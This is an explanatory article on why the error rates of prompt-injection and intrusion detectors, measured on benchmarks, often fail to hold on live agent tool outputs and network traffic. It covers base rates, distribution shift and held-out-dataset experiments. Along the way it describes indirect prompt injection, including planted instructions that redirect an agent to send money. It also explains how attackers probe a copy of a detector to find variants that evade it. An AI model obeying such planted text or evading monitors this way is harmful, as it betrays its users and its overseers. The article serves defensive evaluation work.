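# How classifier error rates measured on benchmarks carry over to live tool outputs and web pages

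## Detectors, their error rates and what a benchmark fixes

In computer security, a detector is a classifier that gives each input a score and flags the input as an attack when the score passes a threshold. Its developers measure how often it errs on a benchmark, a fixed collection of inputs whose correct labels they know. Vendors, researchers and buyers quote those error rates for inputs that the benchmark never contained. Whether the rates still hold depends on how those inputs differ from the benchmark's. Researchers have studied this question for detectors that screen the text an AI agent reads and for detectors that screen network traffic.

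### Agents and networks

A language model takes in text and returns text. An agent is a program that lets such a model act. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes its output, for instance by calling a function that the output names, and feeds the result into the next prompt. The functions are the agent's tools. One tool may search a mailbox, another may read a bank statement, and a third may fetch a web page and pass its text to the model. Any text a tool returns is a tool output, whether it is a long article or a one-line confirmation that a password has changed.

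The model receives the user's request and the tool outputs as one run of text and, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues point out in *AgentDojo* (2024), has no formal way to tell instructions from data. Prompt injection exploits this. NIST distinguishes two forms by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the system's own user types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the user is often the victim. *AgentDojo* is a test environment with 97 simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks, and one of its attacker goals is to make the model send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) presented indirect injection as a new attack vector and demonstrated it on real systems, including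 Microsoft's Bing Chat.

A detector is the easiest defence to add because it needs no change to the agent or the model. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) studies a setup in which a small classifier screens every tool output before the agent sees it. If the classifier flags an output, the system drops that output or stops the task.

Network intrusion detection is much older. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) replaced guidance from 2001, and NIST (2007) wrote in a bulletin that these systems had become an essential part of nearly every organisation's security infrastructure. They watch computers and networks for potentially harmful incidents, and prevention systems also stop them. The arithmetic of errors is the same as for an agent's detector, although a network detector that uses machine learning commonly scores a flow (a record of one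 connection with its endpoints, duration and data volume) instead of a piece of text.

### The rates, from one table of counts

Suppose a detector scores inputs between 0 and 1, its operator sets the threshold at 0.5, and a benchmark contains 500 attacks and 500 benign inputs. The detector catches 450 of the attacks and wrongly flags 10 of the benign inputs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
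| Attacks | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Benign inputs | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| Total | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 450 of 500, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags: 10 of 500, or 2%. Each rate is computed from a single row of the table, so doubling the number of benign inputs of the same kind would not change any of them.

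Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, here 450 of 460, or 97.8%. Because it uses both rows of the table, it depends on prevalence (the base rate), the share of all inputs that are attacks. Prevalence is 50% in this table but rarely that high in live traffic. If one input in a thousand were an attack and the detector kept its 90% recall and 2% FPR, 100,000 inputs would yield 90 caught attacks and 1,998 false alarms, a precision of about 4%. The F1 score, a popular summary metric, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). It is 0.94 for the table and 0.08 for the traffic with rare attacks, although the detector treats any given input the same way in both.

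All of these figures are for one threshold. Lowering it catches more attacks but flags more benign inputs, and raising it does the reverse. An operating point is the recall and FPR that a chosen threshold gives on a stated set of inputs, here 90% and 2%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the operating points for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUROC can't be calculated from the table because it also depends on how the detector ranks inputs away from the threshold. A curve through 2% FPR and 90% recall can have an area anywhere from 0.88 to 0.998.

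Conversely, a high AUROC does not guarantee a usable operating point. Evaluators who worry about false alarms therefore fix a low FPR and report recall at that rate. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) set the FPR at 0.1% because benign traffic is far more common than attacks. At that setting, their detector caught 65.3% of the injections in their benchmark, while PromptGuard, a prominent earlier detector, caught 9.4%.

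### What a benchmark holds fixed

OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit adds automatic checks to language model calls. *Prompt Injection Detection* describes one in which a second model checks whether each tool call and tool output fits what the user wanted. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent calls both a weather function and a function that wires money, the check should trigger. The second model returns a confidence between 0 and 1, and the operator sets the threshold for triggering the check.

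OpenAI tested the check on 1,000 synthetic agent traces (records of a conversation and its tool calls), 500 of them positive. With the default model, gpt-4.1-mini, the AUROC is 0.993 and the recall is 98.6% at a 1% false positive rate. Summarizing this as "catches 98.6% of prompt injections with 1% false alarms" leaves out at least six conditions.

A benchmark fixes the source and format of its benign inputs. Here they are traces that OpenAI synthesised to resemble real ones, and a customer's tools may return quite different text. Format alone can matter a good deal. Liu found that PIGuard, a detector from 2025, gives its maximum score of 1.00 to a harmless *AgentDojo* tool output that merely confirms a password update. Subject matter can change either error rate. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on medical, legal, financial and programming text. In the programming domain, a detector built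 on the small language model DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of attacks, while its FPR stayed low. On legal text it caught nearly all attacks, but its FPR rose. Even for one product, the mix of benign inputs depends on where the detector runs. Jacob and colleagues note that a detector inside a single application receives only that application's requests, whereas one run by a model provider must also handle a vast amount of ordinary chat. Their benchmark covers both settings but leaves out function calling, so the 65.3% above was not measured on tool outputs.

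A benchmark also fixes the set of attacks and the definition of an attack. OpenAI's positive cases are actions that do not fit the user's request: unrelated function calls, harmful operations and leaks of private data. A hidden instruction in a web page that the agent reads and ignores does not obviously belong to any of these categories, but another benchmark would count it as an injection and count a failure to flag it as a miss. Two recall figures for "prompt injection" can therefore be calculated over different kinds of cases. A fixed list of attacks is also a weak test of a defence. Debenedetti and colleagues say they made *AgentDojo* extensible partly because it is very easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack but fails against an attacker who adapts to it. For the same reason, Liu treats recall against published attacks as an upper bound.

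Half the traces in the OpenAI benchmark are attacks, and the precision figures in the documentation apply to a stream with that proportion of attacks. The documentation reports precision at several levels of recall, and the default model's precision is 1.000 up to 95% recall. Another undated version of OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* page reports a different test of the check, on 1,046 *AgentDojo* traces (949 positive and 97 negative) plus 537 synthetic positives. If OpenAI pooled the two sets, attacks made up 94% of the items, and a check that flagged everything would have had a precision of 0.94.

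The same page shows how much a reported rate can depend on the composition of the test set. On *AgentDojo*, the default model's AUROC is 0.987, hardly lower than before, but its recall at 1% FPR is zero. For gpt-5, recall at 1% FPR falls from 99.8% to 58.5%. These results are weak evidence that the check is worse on *AgentDojo*, because the test set has only 97 negatives. A single false alarm gives an FPR of 1.03%, so "recall at 1% FPR" measures recall with no false alarms. Even zero false alarms in 97 trials would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 3%.

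Every quoted pair of error rates depends on a threshold, which is often not the one an operator will use. The sample configuration in OpenAI's documentation sets it at 0.7, but the results give recall only at whatever threshold produced a 1% FPR on the benchmark. Some detectors have no useful threshold at that FPR. With gpt-4.1-nano as the second model, the AUROC on the synthetic traces is 0.943 and precision at 80% recall is 0.982, which means about seven false alarms among 500 negatives, or 1.5%. At 1% FPR, however, recall is zero. The most likely explanation is tied scores. If the model's confidence scores take only a few round values, a handful of benign traces can share the top value with most of the attacks, and no threshold separates them. Where a usable threshold does exist, how it was chosen also matters. Liu, who also reports recall at 1% FPR, chose each threshold on the same benign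 inputs used for the evaluation and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because an operator has to choose in advance.

An error rate also depends on the unit it is counted over. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* treats a whole conversation as one test item, with one expected answer, true or false. In an agent, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the check runs before and after each tool call, so a conversation with ten tool calls has twenty chances for a false alarm, while the benchmark counts one. When Liu replayed *AgentDojo* tasks without any attack, ProtectAI v2, an openly available classifier, flagged 30.1% of the 339 benign tool outputs. The 97 tasks needed three or four outputs each, and 69.1% of them contained at least one flagged output, so a system that stops at the first flag would have failed more than two thirds of the tasks. In network monitoring, the natural unit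 for people who read the alerts is the day. On a network with a million benign flows daily, a false positive rate of 0.1% means a thousand false alarms every day.

Finally, a benchmark only records a flag, but a live system may act on it. In blocking mode, the system stops a flagged input or action. In warn-only mode, it lets the flagged input through with a warning to the model or to a person. In shadow mode, it only records the flag. In OpenAI's toolkit, a flag blocks execution by default, as OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains, but a developer can suppress the block so that the response comes back as usual and the application can look up the flag afterwards. For agents, the toolkit by default rejects only the flagged tool call or output and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. A separate setting halts the run. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* adds the option of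 pausing until a person or a policy approves a sensitive action. At the same FPR, a false alarm can therefore block a single lookup, delay the user's task or end it. If a check fails to run, for example because of an invalid model name, the toolkit reports by default that nothing tripped. Any attack in that input is then missed, which lowers recall in a way the benchmark could not have measured.

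An operator who reuses a published rate will rarely match all of these conditions. When the inputs in use differ from those in the test, statisticians call it distribution shift. They distinguish changes in the mix of inputs (covariate shift), in prevalence alone (label shift) and in the correct label for the same input (concept shift). Whether the published rate still holds depends on which conditions change and by how much.

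## Theory: which error rates survive a change of inputs

The three kinds of distribution shift differ in what they leave unchanged, and that decides which error rates an operator can carry over. Let x stand for an input and y for its label, attack or benign. A benchmark has a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives a probability to every combination of input and label. Live traffic has another, q(x, y). Any such distribution factors in two ways:

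p(x, y) = p(y) · p(x | y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The first product corresponds to drawing a label and then an input with that label. p(attack) is the prevalence of attacks, and p(x | attack) describes how inputs are distributed among attacks. The second product corresponds to drawing an input and then its label, and p(attack | x) is the probability that a given input x is an attack.

Under label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which more patients have the disease but its symptoms are unchanged. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a model's only feature is whether the patient coughs. Normally a cough is weak evidence of pneumonia, but during an epidemic the probability of pneumonia given a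 cough may rise considerably. An analyst who assumed covariate shift would hold that probability fixed and underestimate the number of cases.

Concept shift is a change in the labelling rule. For example, a software project's README might tell its reader to run an install script. An operator whose agents set up software would label that instruction benign. If the operator later restricts the agents to summarising projects, the same instruction may count as an injection.

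The README line also shows why covariate shift and label shift are hard to tell apart in practice. If the text alone always determined the label, p(attack | x) would be 0 or 1 for every input, a rise in prevalence would only change the mix of inputs, and label shift would be a special case of covariate shift. But a detector that reads a tool output without the user's request will receive some texts that are attacks in one context and harmless in another, and for those texts the two assumptions lead to different results.

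### Recall and the false-positive rate under each shift

A detector with a fixed threshold flags some inputs and lets the rest through. Its recall is the probability that it flags an input drawn from p(x | attack), and its FPR is the probability that it flags one drawn from p(x | benign). Neither rate depends on prevalence, so both stay the same under pure label shift, however rare attacks become. Lipton and colleagues prove this for any fixed classifier. The output depends on the label only through the input, so if the distribution of inputs with a given label doesn't change, neither does the distribution of outputs. The ROC curve and the AUROC also stay the same, since both come from the same two distributions.

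Precision, accuracy and F1 combine results on attacks and benign inputs, so they change when the proportion of attacks changes. The detector in the earlier table, with 90% recall and a 2% FPR, has an accuracy of 94% on its balanced benchmark. With one attack in a thousand inputs, its accuracy rises to 98.0%, even though nearly all its flags are then false alarms. A detector that never flagged anything would reach 99.9%. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) rejects accuracy as a measure of intrusion detection for this reason. Correctly ignoring harmless traffic has no value to the defender, but it accounts for nearly all the correct decisions that accuracy counts.

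Covariate shift offers no such protection. Written with the second factorisation, recall is

recall = [sum of p(x) · p(attack | x) over flagged inputs] ÷ [sum of p(x) · p(attack | x) over all inputs]

and the FPR has the same form with "benign" in place of "attack". When p(x) changes, every term in both sums gets a new weight. The ratio stays the same only by coincidence or if the detector does equally well on every kind of input.

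Suppose a company connects its agent to a database of support tickets. The agent now reads many short records full of field names, identifiers and phrases like "reset password". These records are benign but look unlike the benign inputs in most benchmarks, so the FPR will probably change. Recall is likely to change too, because the detector scores an indirect prompt injection together with the document around it. The same planted instruction therefore produces a different input in a 40-word ticket than in a 4,000-word article.

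Detection rates and false alarm rates can also change independently. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) discusses a large evaluation of intrusion detectors that Lincoln Labs carried out for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Detection rates fell sharply on previously unknown attacks, but false alarm rates did not rise to match. Axelsson suspected the reason was that the experimenters had varied the attacks between training and test data but not the background traffic. He could not check because US export restrictions prevented him from getting the data. If he was right, the false alarm rate held steady because of the test's design, and the result is not evidence that it would do so on new networks.

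AUROC can also stay the same while the error rates at a fixed threshold change. Suppose benign and attack scores are normally distributed with means 0 and 3.34, both with standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2.05. This gives about the same 2% FPR and 90% recall as before, with an AUROC of 0.99. Now suppose a new document format adds 1 to every score. The AUROC is still 0.99 because attacks rank the same relative to benign inputs, but at the old threshold the FPR rises to about 15% and recall to about 99%. The operator could fix this by raising the threshold, but would first have to find out that the scores had shifted.

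### Precision and the base rate

Let π be the prevalence, R the recall and F the FPR. Of all inputs, a share πR are attacks that the detector flags, and a share (1 − π)F are benign inputs that it flags. Precision is the first share divided by the total of both:

precision = πR ÷ (πR + (1 − π)F)

The formula is Bayes' theorem, and it is easier to use as odds:

precision ÷ (1 − precision) = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [R ÷ F]

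A flag therefore multiplies the odds that an input is an attack by R/F, the recall divided by the false positive rate (FPR), which doctors call the positive likelihood ratio. With 90% recall and a 2% FPR, the multiplier is 45. When attacks are rare, at least half the flags are real only if the FPR is no higher than about πR, where π is the fraction of inputs that are attacks.

Axelsson worked this through for a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. He assumed that it logged 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffered two intrusions a day, each of which left traces in ten records. Twenty records in a million gives a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. With perfect recall and an FPR of 1 in 100,000,

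precision = 0.00002 ÷ (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67

so about two alarms in three are real (Axelsson gives 66%). Cutting recall to a more realistic 0.7 lowers precision only to 58%. Raising the FPR to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%, even with perfect recall. In counts, he treats each group of ten records as one event, which makes 100,000 events a day, and an FPR of 1 in 1,000 then means 100 false alarms beside at most two real ones.

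Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, not the ability to recognise attacks, limits what an intrusion detector can do. He had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he borrowed from research on power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested to him that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. He also assumed the prevalence of intrusions, and said future work should replace that assumption with measurement. His conclusion does not depend much on the exact figure, though. Even if intrusions were ten times as common as he assumed, precision at an FPR of 1 in 1,000 would be only about 17%.

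Two decades later Erbacher found that researchers were still publishing detectors with false alarm rates far above what Axelsson had asked for. He took a 2011 figure for one network's incoming traffic, 2.5 terabytes a day, and converted it to about 120 million packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of those packets produces about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handles 12 alerts an hour, the organisation would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. This is a worst case because it counts every flagged packet as a separate alert, and Erbacher allows that counting by session is less of a problem. Even if each alert covered a thousand packets, dismissing the false alarms from a single tool would occupy 37 analysts per shift.

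He also found that the literature defines "false alarm rate" in conflicting ways. Some authors use it for the FPR, others for the share of flags that are false (one minus precision), and a few for the miss rate. Only the FPR and the miss rate stay the same under label shift. Erbacher mentions a test set in which 40% of the items are attacks. If a detector has 90% recall and a 2% FPR, 3.2% of its flags on such a set are false. When one item in a thousand is an attack, 95.7% of its flags are false. A buyer who mistook the 3.2% for an FPR would be badly misled.

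### Mixtures of input types

Benign inputs come in types: articles, emails, database records, confirmations. If the detector's FPR on type k is F₁ for the first type, F₂ for the second and so on, and w₁, w₂, … are the shares of those types among benign inputs, the law of total probability gives

F = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prose and 30% of tool records. On a benchmark with 90% prose and 10% records, its overall false positive rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. An agent that mostly queries databases might see the reverse mix, which would raise the overall rate to 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.1%, even though the detector's rate on each type is unchanged.

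The overall FPR always lies between the lowest and highest rates for individual types. An operator who knows the rate for each type but not the future mix can therefore plan for the highest rate. A pooled figure alone does not allow this, since 3.9% could come from a detector that errs equally on every type or from one that fails on a type the operator uses heavily. The rule also needs a rate for every type. A benchmark made up entirely of prose would give this detector an FPR of 1%, and the 30% rate could not be calculated from that figure.

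The same rule applies to recall, with each attack type weighted by its share of attacks. Suppose a detector catches 95% of blatant injections, such as a bare command to ignore all earlier instructions, and 45% of subtle ones that pass for part of the document. If 90% of the benchmark's attacks are blatant, recall on the benchmark is 90%. If only 10% of attacks in live traffic are blatant, recall there is 50%.

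Averaging does not help with the threshold. Suppose benign prose scores 0.1 and prose attacks 0.5, while benign records score 0.7 and attacks in records 0.9. The detector separates attacks from benign inputs perfectly within each type, but no single threshold works for both types. A threshold of 0.4 flags every benign record, 0.8 misses every prose attack, and 0.6 does both. If each type supplies half the attacks and half the benign inputs, the pooled AUROC is 0.75. Separate thresholds would eliminate the errors in this example if the operator knows the type of each input. For tool outputs, the type is often easy to determine from which tool the agent called.

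### Reweighting a benchmark

The mixture rule is a simple case of importance weighting. Lipton and colleagues credit Shimodaira (2000) with proposing to correct a model for covariate shift by weighting each training example by q(x)/p(x), the ratio of its probability in live use to its probability in the benchmark. The same weights can correct an estimated error rate, so that an input nine times as common in live traffic as in the benchmark counts nine times.

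Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 benign inputs, 900 of them prose and 100 tool records, and the detector flags 9 prose inputs and 30 records. The unweighted false positive rate is 39 in 1,000, or 3.9%. If live traffic is 10% prose and 90% records, each input is weighted by its type's share of live traffic divided by its share of the benchmark, which is 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 for prose and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for records. The weighted total of flags is 9 × 0.11 + 30 × 9 = 271, so the estimated live rate is 27.1%. This is much less certain than an estimate from 1,000 equally weighted inputs would be, because it depends almost entirely on the 100 records. A rough 95% interval runs from 19% to 35%.

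The method needs every kind of live input to occur in the benchmark. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) includes this condition in its definition of covariate shift. Where p(x) is zero and q(x) is not, the ratio is undefined and there is no example to weight. Software may return a number anyway. If the benchmark contains only prose and 90% of the live stream is records, the software can only redistribute weight among the prose items, so its FPR estimate will be near 1% when the true figure is 27.1%.

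Text almost never meets the condition literally, since hardly any live document appears word for word in a benchmark. Analysts have to group inputs by type, length, language or some numerical representation of their content, and weight the groups. They then assume that the detector errs equally often on benchmark and live inputs within a group. This assumption is doubtful when the groups are coarse, because a group such as "tool records" may include both weather readings and a log of shell commands. Finer groups make it more plausible, but many of them will contain few benchmark items or none.

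Under label shift, the weights are q(y)/p(y), one for attacks and one for benign inputs. Applying them corrects precision and accuracy but doesn't change recall or FPR. An operator has to know the live prevalence of attacks to use them.

### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

If recall and FPR are known and still hold, the share of live inputs that the detector flags is enough to estimate prevalence. Call that share f. It consists of flagged attacks and flagged benign inputs, f = πR + (1 − π)F, and solving for π gives

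π = (f − F) ÷ (R − F)

Epidemiologists use this to correct survey results from imperfect tests and call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Lipton and colleagues derive the version for any number of classes, which replaces the two rates with a confusion matrix. This table shows how often the classifier gives each output for each true label. They credit earlier work in epidemiology from 1966 and by Saerens and others from 2002. The method works even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, as long as the matrix has an inverse. With two classes, this requires only that recall and FPR differ.

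Suppose a detector flags 2% of live inputs and its benchmark rates are 90% recall and 1% FPR. The estimated prevalence is (0.02 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or about 1.1%. But if the FPR on live traffic is 2%, the estimate falls to zero and the flags are no evidence of attacks. If the FPR is 3%, the estimate is negative, a sign that an assumption is wrong. Errors in recall affect the estimate less. If recall were 60% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise from 1.1% to 1.7%.

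Sampling error in the benchmark can cause this even without any shift. An FPR of 1% measured on 500 benign inputs is five false alarms, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. With those limits in the formula, the prevalence could be anything from zero to 1.9%. Collecting more live traffic would make the flag rate more precise but would not reduce this uncertainty. When attacks are rare, prevalence correction depends on a small difference between the flag rate and the FPR, and the FPR, which comes from the benchmark, is usually the less certain of the two.

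An operator who watches the flag rate over time faces the same ambiguity. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a model whose rate of pneumonia predictions suddenly rises from 0.1% of patients to 5%. Under label shift, a change in the rate of positive predictions implies a change in prevalence, and they build a statistical test on this. But for a detector on tool outputs, a jump from 1% to 5% could equally come from a wave of attacks or from a new tool whose unusual but harmless outputs the classifier flags by mistake.

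### What unlabelled inputs cannot settle

Garg and colleagues prove that, even with perfect knowledge of the benchmark distribution and of the live inputs, nobody can determine a classifier's live accuracy without assumptions about the shift. The accuracy depends on q(y | x), the probability of each label given a live input, and unlabelled inputs carry no information about that. Assumptions are enough only if they determine a single q(y | x). Assuming covariate shift does this, and so does assuming label shift, but the two usually give different results. In their example, the data come from two overlapping bell curves whose proportions change, and the correct estimate under one assumption is wrong under the other for every classifier.

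The counts from the earlier table show how much the answers can differ. Suppose the detector in that table now flags 10% of live inputs, and the operator has no live labels. At least three explanations are consistent with that 10% rate.

| Assumption about live traffic | Prevalence | Recall | FPR | Precision | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and benign inputs look as they did in the benchmark (label shift) | 9.1% | 90% | 2% | 81.8% | 2.7% |
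| Flagged and unflagged inputs are each as likely to be attacks as in the benchmark (a simple covariate shift) | 18.1% | 54% | 0.3% | 97.8% | 8.6% |
| There are no attacks, and a new benign format sets off the detector | 0% | undefined | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The flag rate is the same in all three rows. The first two rows both contain real attacks, one twice as many as the other, while every flag in the third is a mistake. An operator can tell which row applies only with outside knowledge, such as a recent change of tools, or by labelling some live inputs.

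A weaker guarantee is an upper limit on the live error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove one for classifiers drawn from a fixed family. The error on the new inputs is at most the error on the old inputs, plus a measure of how different the two sets of inputs are, plus the combined error of the single classifier in the family that does best on both sets together. With finite samples, the limit also includes an allowance for sampling error. Their opening example is a spam filter trained on one group's email and used for a new user. It should carry over reasonably well if people mostly agree on what spam is and the new user's email is similar enough to the group's.

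An analyst can approximate the middle term without labels by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The worse this classifier does, the more alike the two sets are. The last term is small when one rule could label both sets correctly, but checking that requires labels from the new set. If no rule in the family works for both, for example because the definition of an attack has changed, a low benchmark error is no reason to expect a low live error.

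For detectors, the upper bound on error is often too high to be useful. A simple classifier can probably tell database records from benchmark prompts almost perfectly by punctuation alone. The middle term is then close to its maximum, and the theorem allows any error up to 100%, though the actual error may be far lower. The bound also applies to total error, which is the wrong measure when attacks are rare. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a detector that misses every attack and raises no false alarms has a total error of 0.1%.

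### Sensitivity and specificity in medicine

Doctors face the same problem with diagnostic tests. In medicine, recall is called sensitivity, and one minus the FPR is called specificity. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives the usual view that sensitivity and specificity are stable for practical purposes, while precision changes with how common the disease is. Treating those two rates as stable is the label-shift assumption. The article also notes that they can vary with prevalence in practice, but leaves that aside as an advanced topic.

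In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a test can seem more accurate than it is if its evaluators choose too narrow a range of diseased or healthy patients. They cited the carcinoembryonic antigen and nitro-blue tetrazolium tests, which had caused early optimism and then disillusionment. They thought better-designed evaluations might have prevented that disillusionment.

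*An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* argues that a test's sensitivity can differ between populations because most tests put a cut-off on a continuous trait, and populations differ in how severe their disease is. Patients just past the cut-off are easy to misclassify, so sensitivity will be lower in a population with many of them than in one with mostly advanced cases. The article traces the mistaken idea that sensitivity is fixed to Ledley and Lusted, who took it to depend on the physiology of the disease and not on the population.

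*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* uses a simulation to estimate the size of this effect. The simulation keeps the threshold for disease fixed and varies the population's average value of the underlying trait. As disease becomes rarer, sensitivity falls and specificity rises. Each varies by 30%, and the likelihood ratios change tenfold. The positive likelihood ratio is the multiplier R/F in the odds formula above, so applying a specialist clinic's ratio in general practice could give a very inaccurate estimate of precision, even after correcting for prevalence.

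Real medical tests behave in much the same way. Among published studies of the same test, specificity tends to be lower where the disease is more common, and sensitivity or specificity can differ by as much as 40 percentage points between the settings with the lowest and highest prevalence. These differences come from the factors that raise prevalence at a clinic, such as referral by another doctor, rather than from prevalence itself. Those factors also change how sick the patients are and what other conditions people without the disease have.

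In security, as in medical referral, earlier filters can change which cases reach a detector. If a mail provider removes crude injections before an agent opens the mailbox, the detector behind it receives fewer attacks, and those it receives are harder to detect. Prevalence and recall then both fall, which cannot happen under pure label shift. Benchmark makers also often take attacks from one source and benign inputs from another, which is like testing a medical device on hospital patients and healthy volunteers, with nobody in between. The medical pattern does not predict which way a given detector's error rates will move, but it is a good reason to doubt that they stay constant just because their definitions do not include prevalence.

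### Attackers who choose their inputs

Recall carries over less well than the FPR because attackers, unlike diseases, may study the test. Label shift requires p(x | attack) to stay fixed, but attackers control that distribution and gain from shifting it toward texts that score below the threshold and still redirect the agent.

A benchmark's recall is an average over a list of attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a detector misses 10% of the variants an attacker can write, each independently of the others, and the attacker can first test them on a copy of the detector. After 22 attempts, the attacker has about a 90% chance (1 − 0.9²²) of having found at least one variant that gets through. If the attacker then plants that variant everywhere, recall against this attacker is close to zero, even though the benchmark's 90% was correct for the attacks on its list.

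Axelsson made the same point about intrusion detectors that rely on signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. Makers cannot keep the signatures secret once a product is on sale, and the more capable intruders will vary their methods to avoid them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that most of 12 published defences for language models failed against attackers who adapted to them, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success for the majority of the 12.

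The argument has limits. Some attackers copy published strings without testing them, and recall on a list of such strings may be about right for that group. Others do not know which detector a target uses, or cannot query it often enough to learn much. Rewording an attack to lower the detector's score may also weaken its effect on the agent. If half of live attacks are copies that the detector catches 90% of the time and the other half are tested variants that it always misses, overall recall is 45%. No benchmark can supply the real mix of copies and variants, because it depends on who is attacking and how much the target is worth to them.

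People who write ordinary web pages and emails have no comparable motive to look like attackers. Their writing changes over time for other reasons, so an FPR measured on a recent sample of live benign inputs should hold for a while. The exception is when an attacker deliberately triggers false alarms, for instance by planting harmless text that resembles an injection. Axelsson recalls old advice that the best time to attempt a break-in is during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and respond more slowly.

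## Experiments that hold out whole datasets

A detector's recall and FPR can both change on a new kind of text, and the only way to measure by how much is to keep some kinds of text out of training and then test the detector on them. Developers of prompt-attack detectors usually pool and shuffle several public datasets instead, then set part of the pool aside for testing, so every dataset supplies both training and test examples.

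### How a random split hides the shift

A common version of this is five-fold cross-validation. The experimenter divides the shuffled pool into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The classifier is tested on texts it hasn't seen, but it has trained on other texts from the same sources.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, combines 18 public datasets into one benchmark. About 10,000 of the benchmark's samples come from Mosscap, a collection of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. All of these samples are attacks, and all contain the same system prompt, which gives the password as LIGHTHOUSE. A rule that flags any text containing "LIGHTHOUSE" would catch every Mosscap attack in a random test split but be useless on other data.

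Researchers call a feature like this a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the data at hand for reasons unrelated to what makes a text an attack. Shortcuts help a classifier most when a dataset is all attacks or all benign, since recognising the dataset then gives the label. Fomin merged one very small dataset into Mosscap for the main tests, which left six datasets of attacks only, five of benign text only and six that mix the two. A classifier that used only the identity of each text's dataset, and always gave that dataset's more common label, would be right on about 90% of the 105,034 samples.

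### Leaving one dataset out

A leave-one-dataset-out test measures a classifier on new text from a source that was not in its training data. The experimenter removes one dataset, trains a fresh classifier on all the others and uses it to score the removed one. The experimenter repeats this for every dataset, so 17 datasets require 17 classifiers. The experimenter must set the threshold without looking at the removed dataset. The test gives a recall if that dataset contains only attacks, and an FPR if it contains only benign text. Fomin took the procedure from research on classifiers that must work in new domains and applied it to prompt attacks.

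The classifiers in this experiment are linear probes. As a language model processes a text, it produces lists of numbers called activations, and a linear probe uses a simple method to turn one such list into a score. Fomin's main probe is a logistic regression on the 4,096 activations in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, taken at the end of the user's message.

This probe's AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. Fomin repeated the comparison on three other models from Google and Alibaba, and their AUROCs were all above 0.99 under cross-validation and between 0.829 and 0.920 on left-out datasets. Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points across the four models, though the published AUROCs for the model with the lowest left-out score, 0.998 and 0.829, differ by 16.9.

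Six of the datasets have official test sets, so the probe can be tested on the same source both when that source is included in its training data and when it is held out.

| Dataset | Contents | Measure | Source in training | Source left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | all attacks | recall | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron emails | all benign | FPR | 0.8% | 17.4% |
| jayavibhav | 50% attacks | accuracy | 94.5% | 69.1% |
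| Qualifire | 40% attacks | accuracy | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| deepset | 37% attacks | accuracy | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% attacks | accuracy | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the small differences in the last two rows mean little. Sampling can't easily explain the large ones. The FPR on Enron, a collection of real office emails, rises about twentyfold. One likely reason is that without Enron, nearly all the emails left in the training data come from attack datasets, so an email layout becomes a sign of an attack. Cross-validation did not reveal this error, which would matter to an operator whose agent reads a mailbox.

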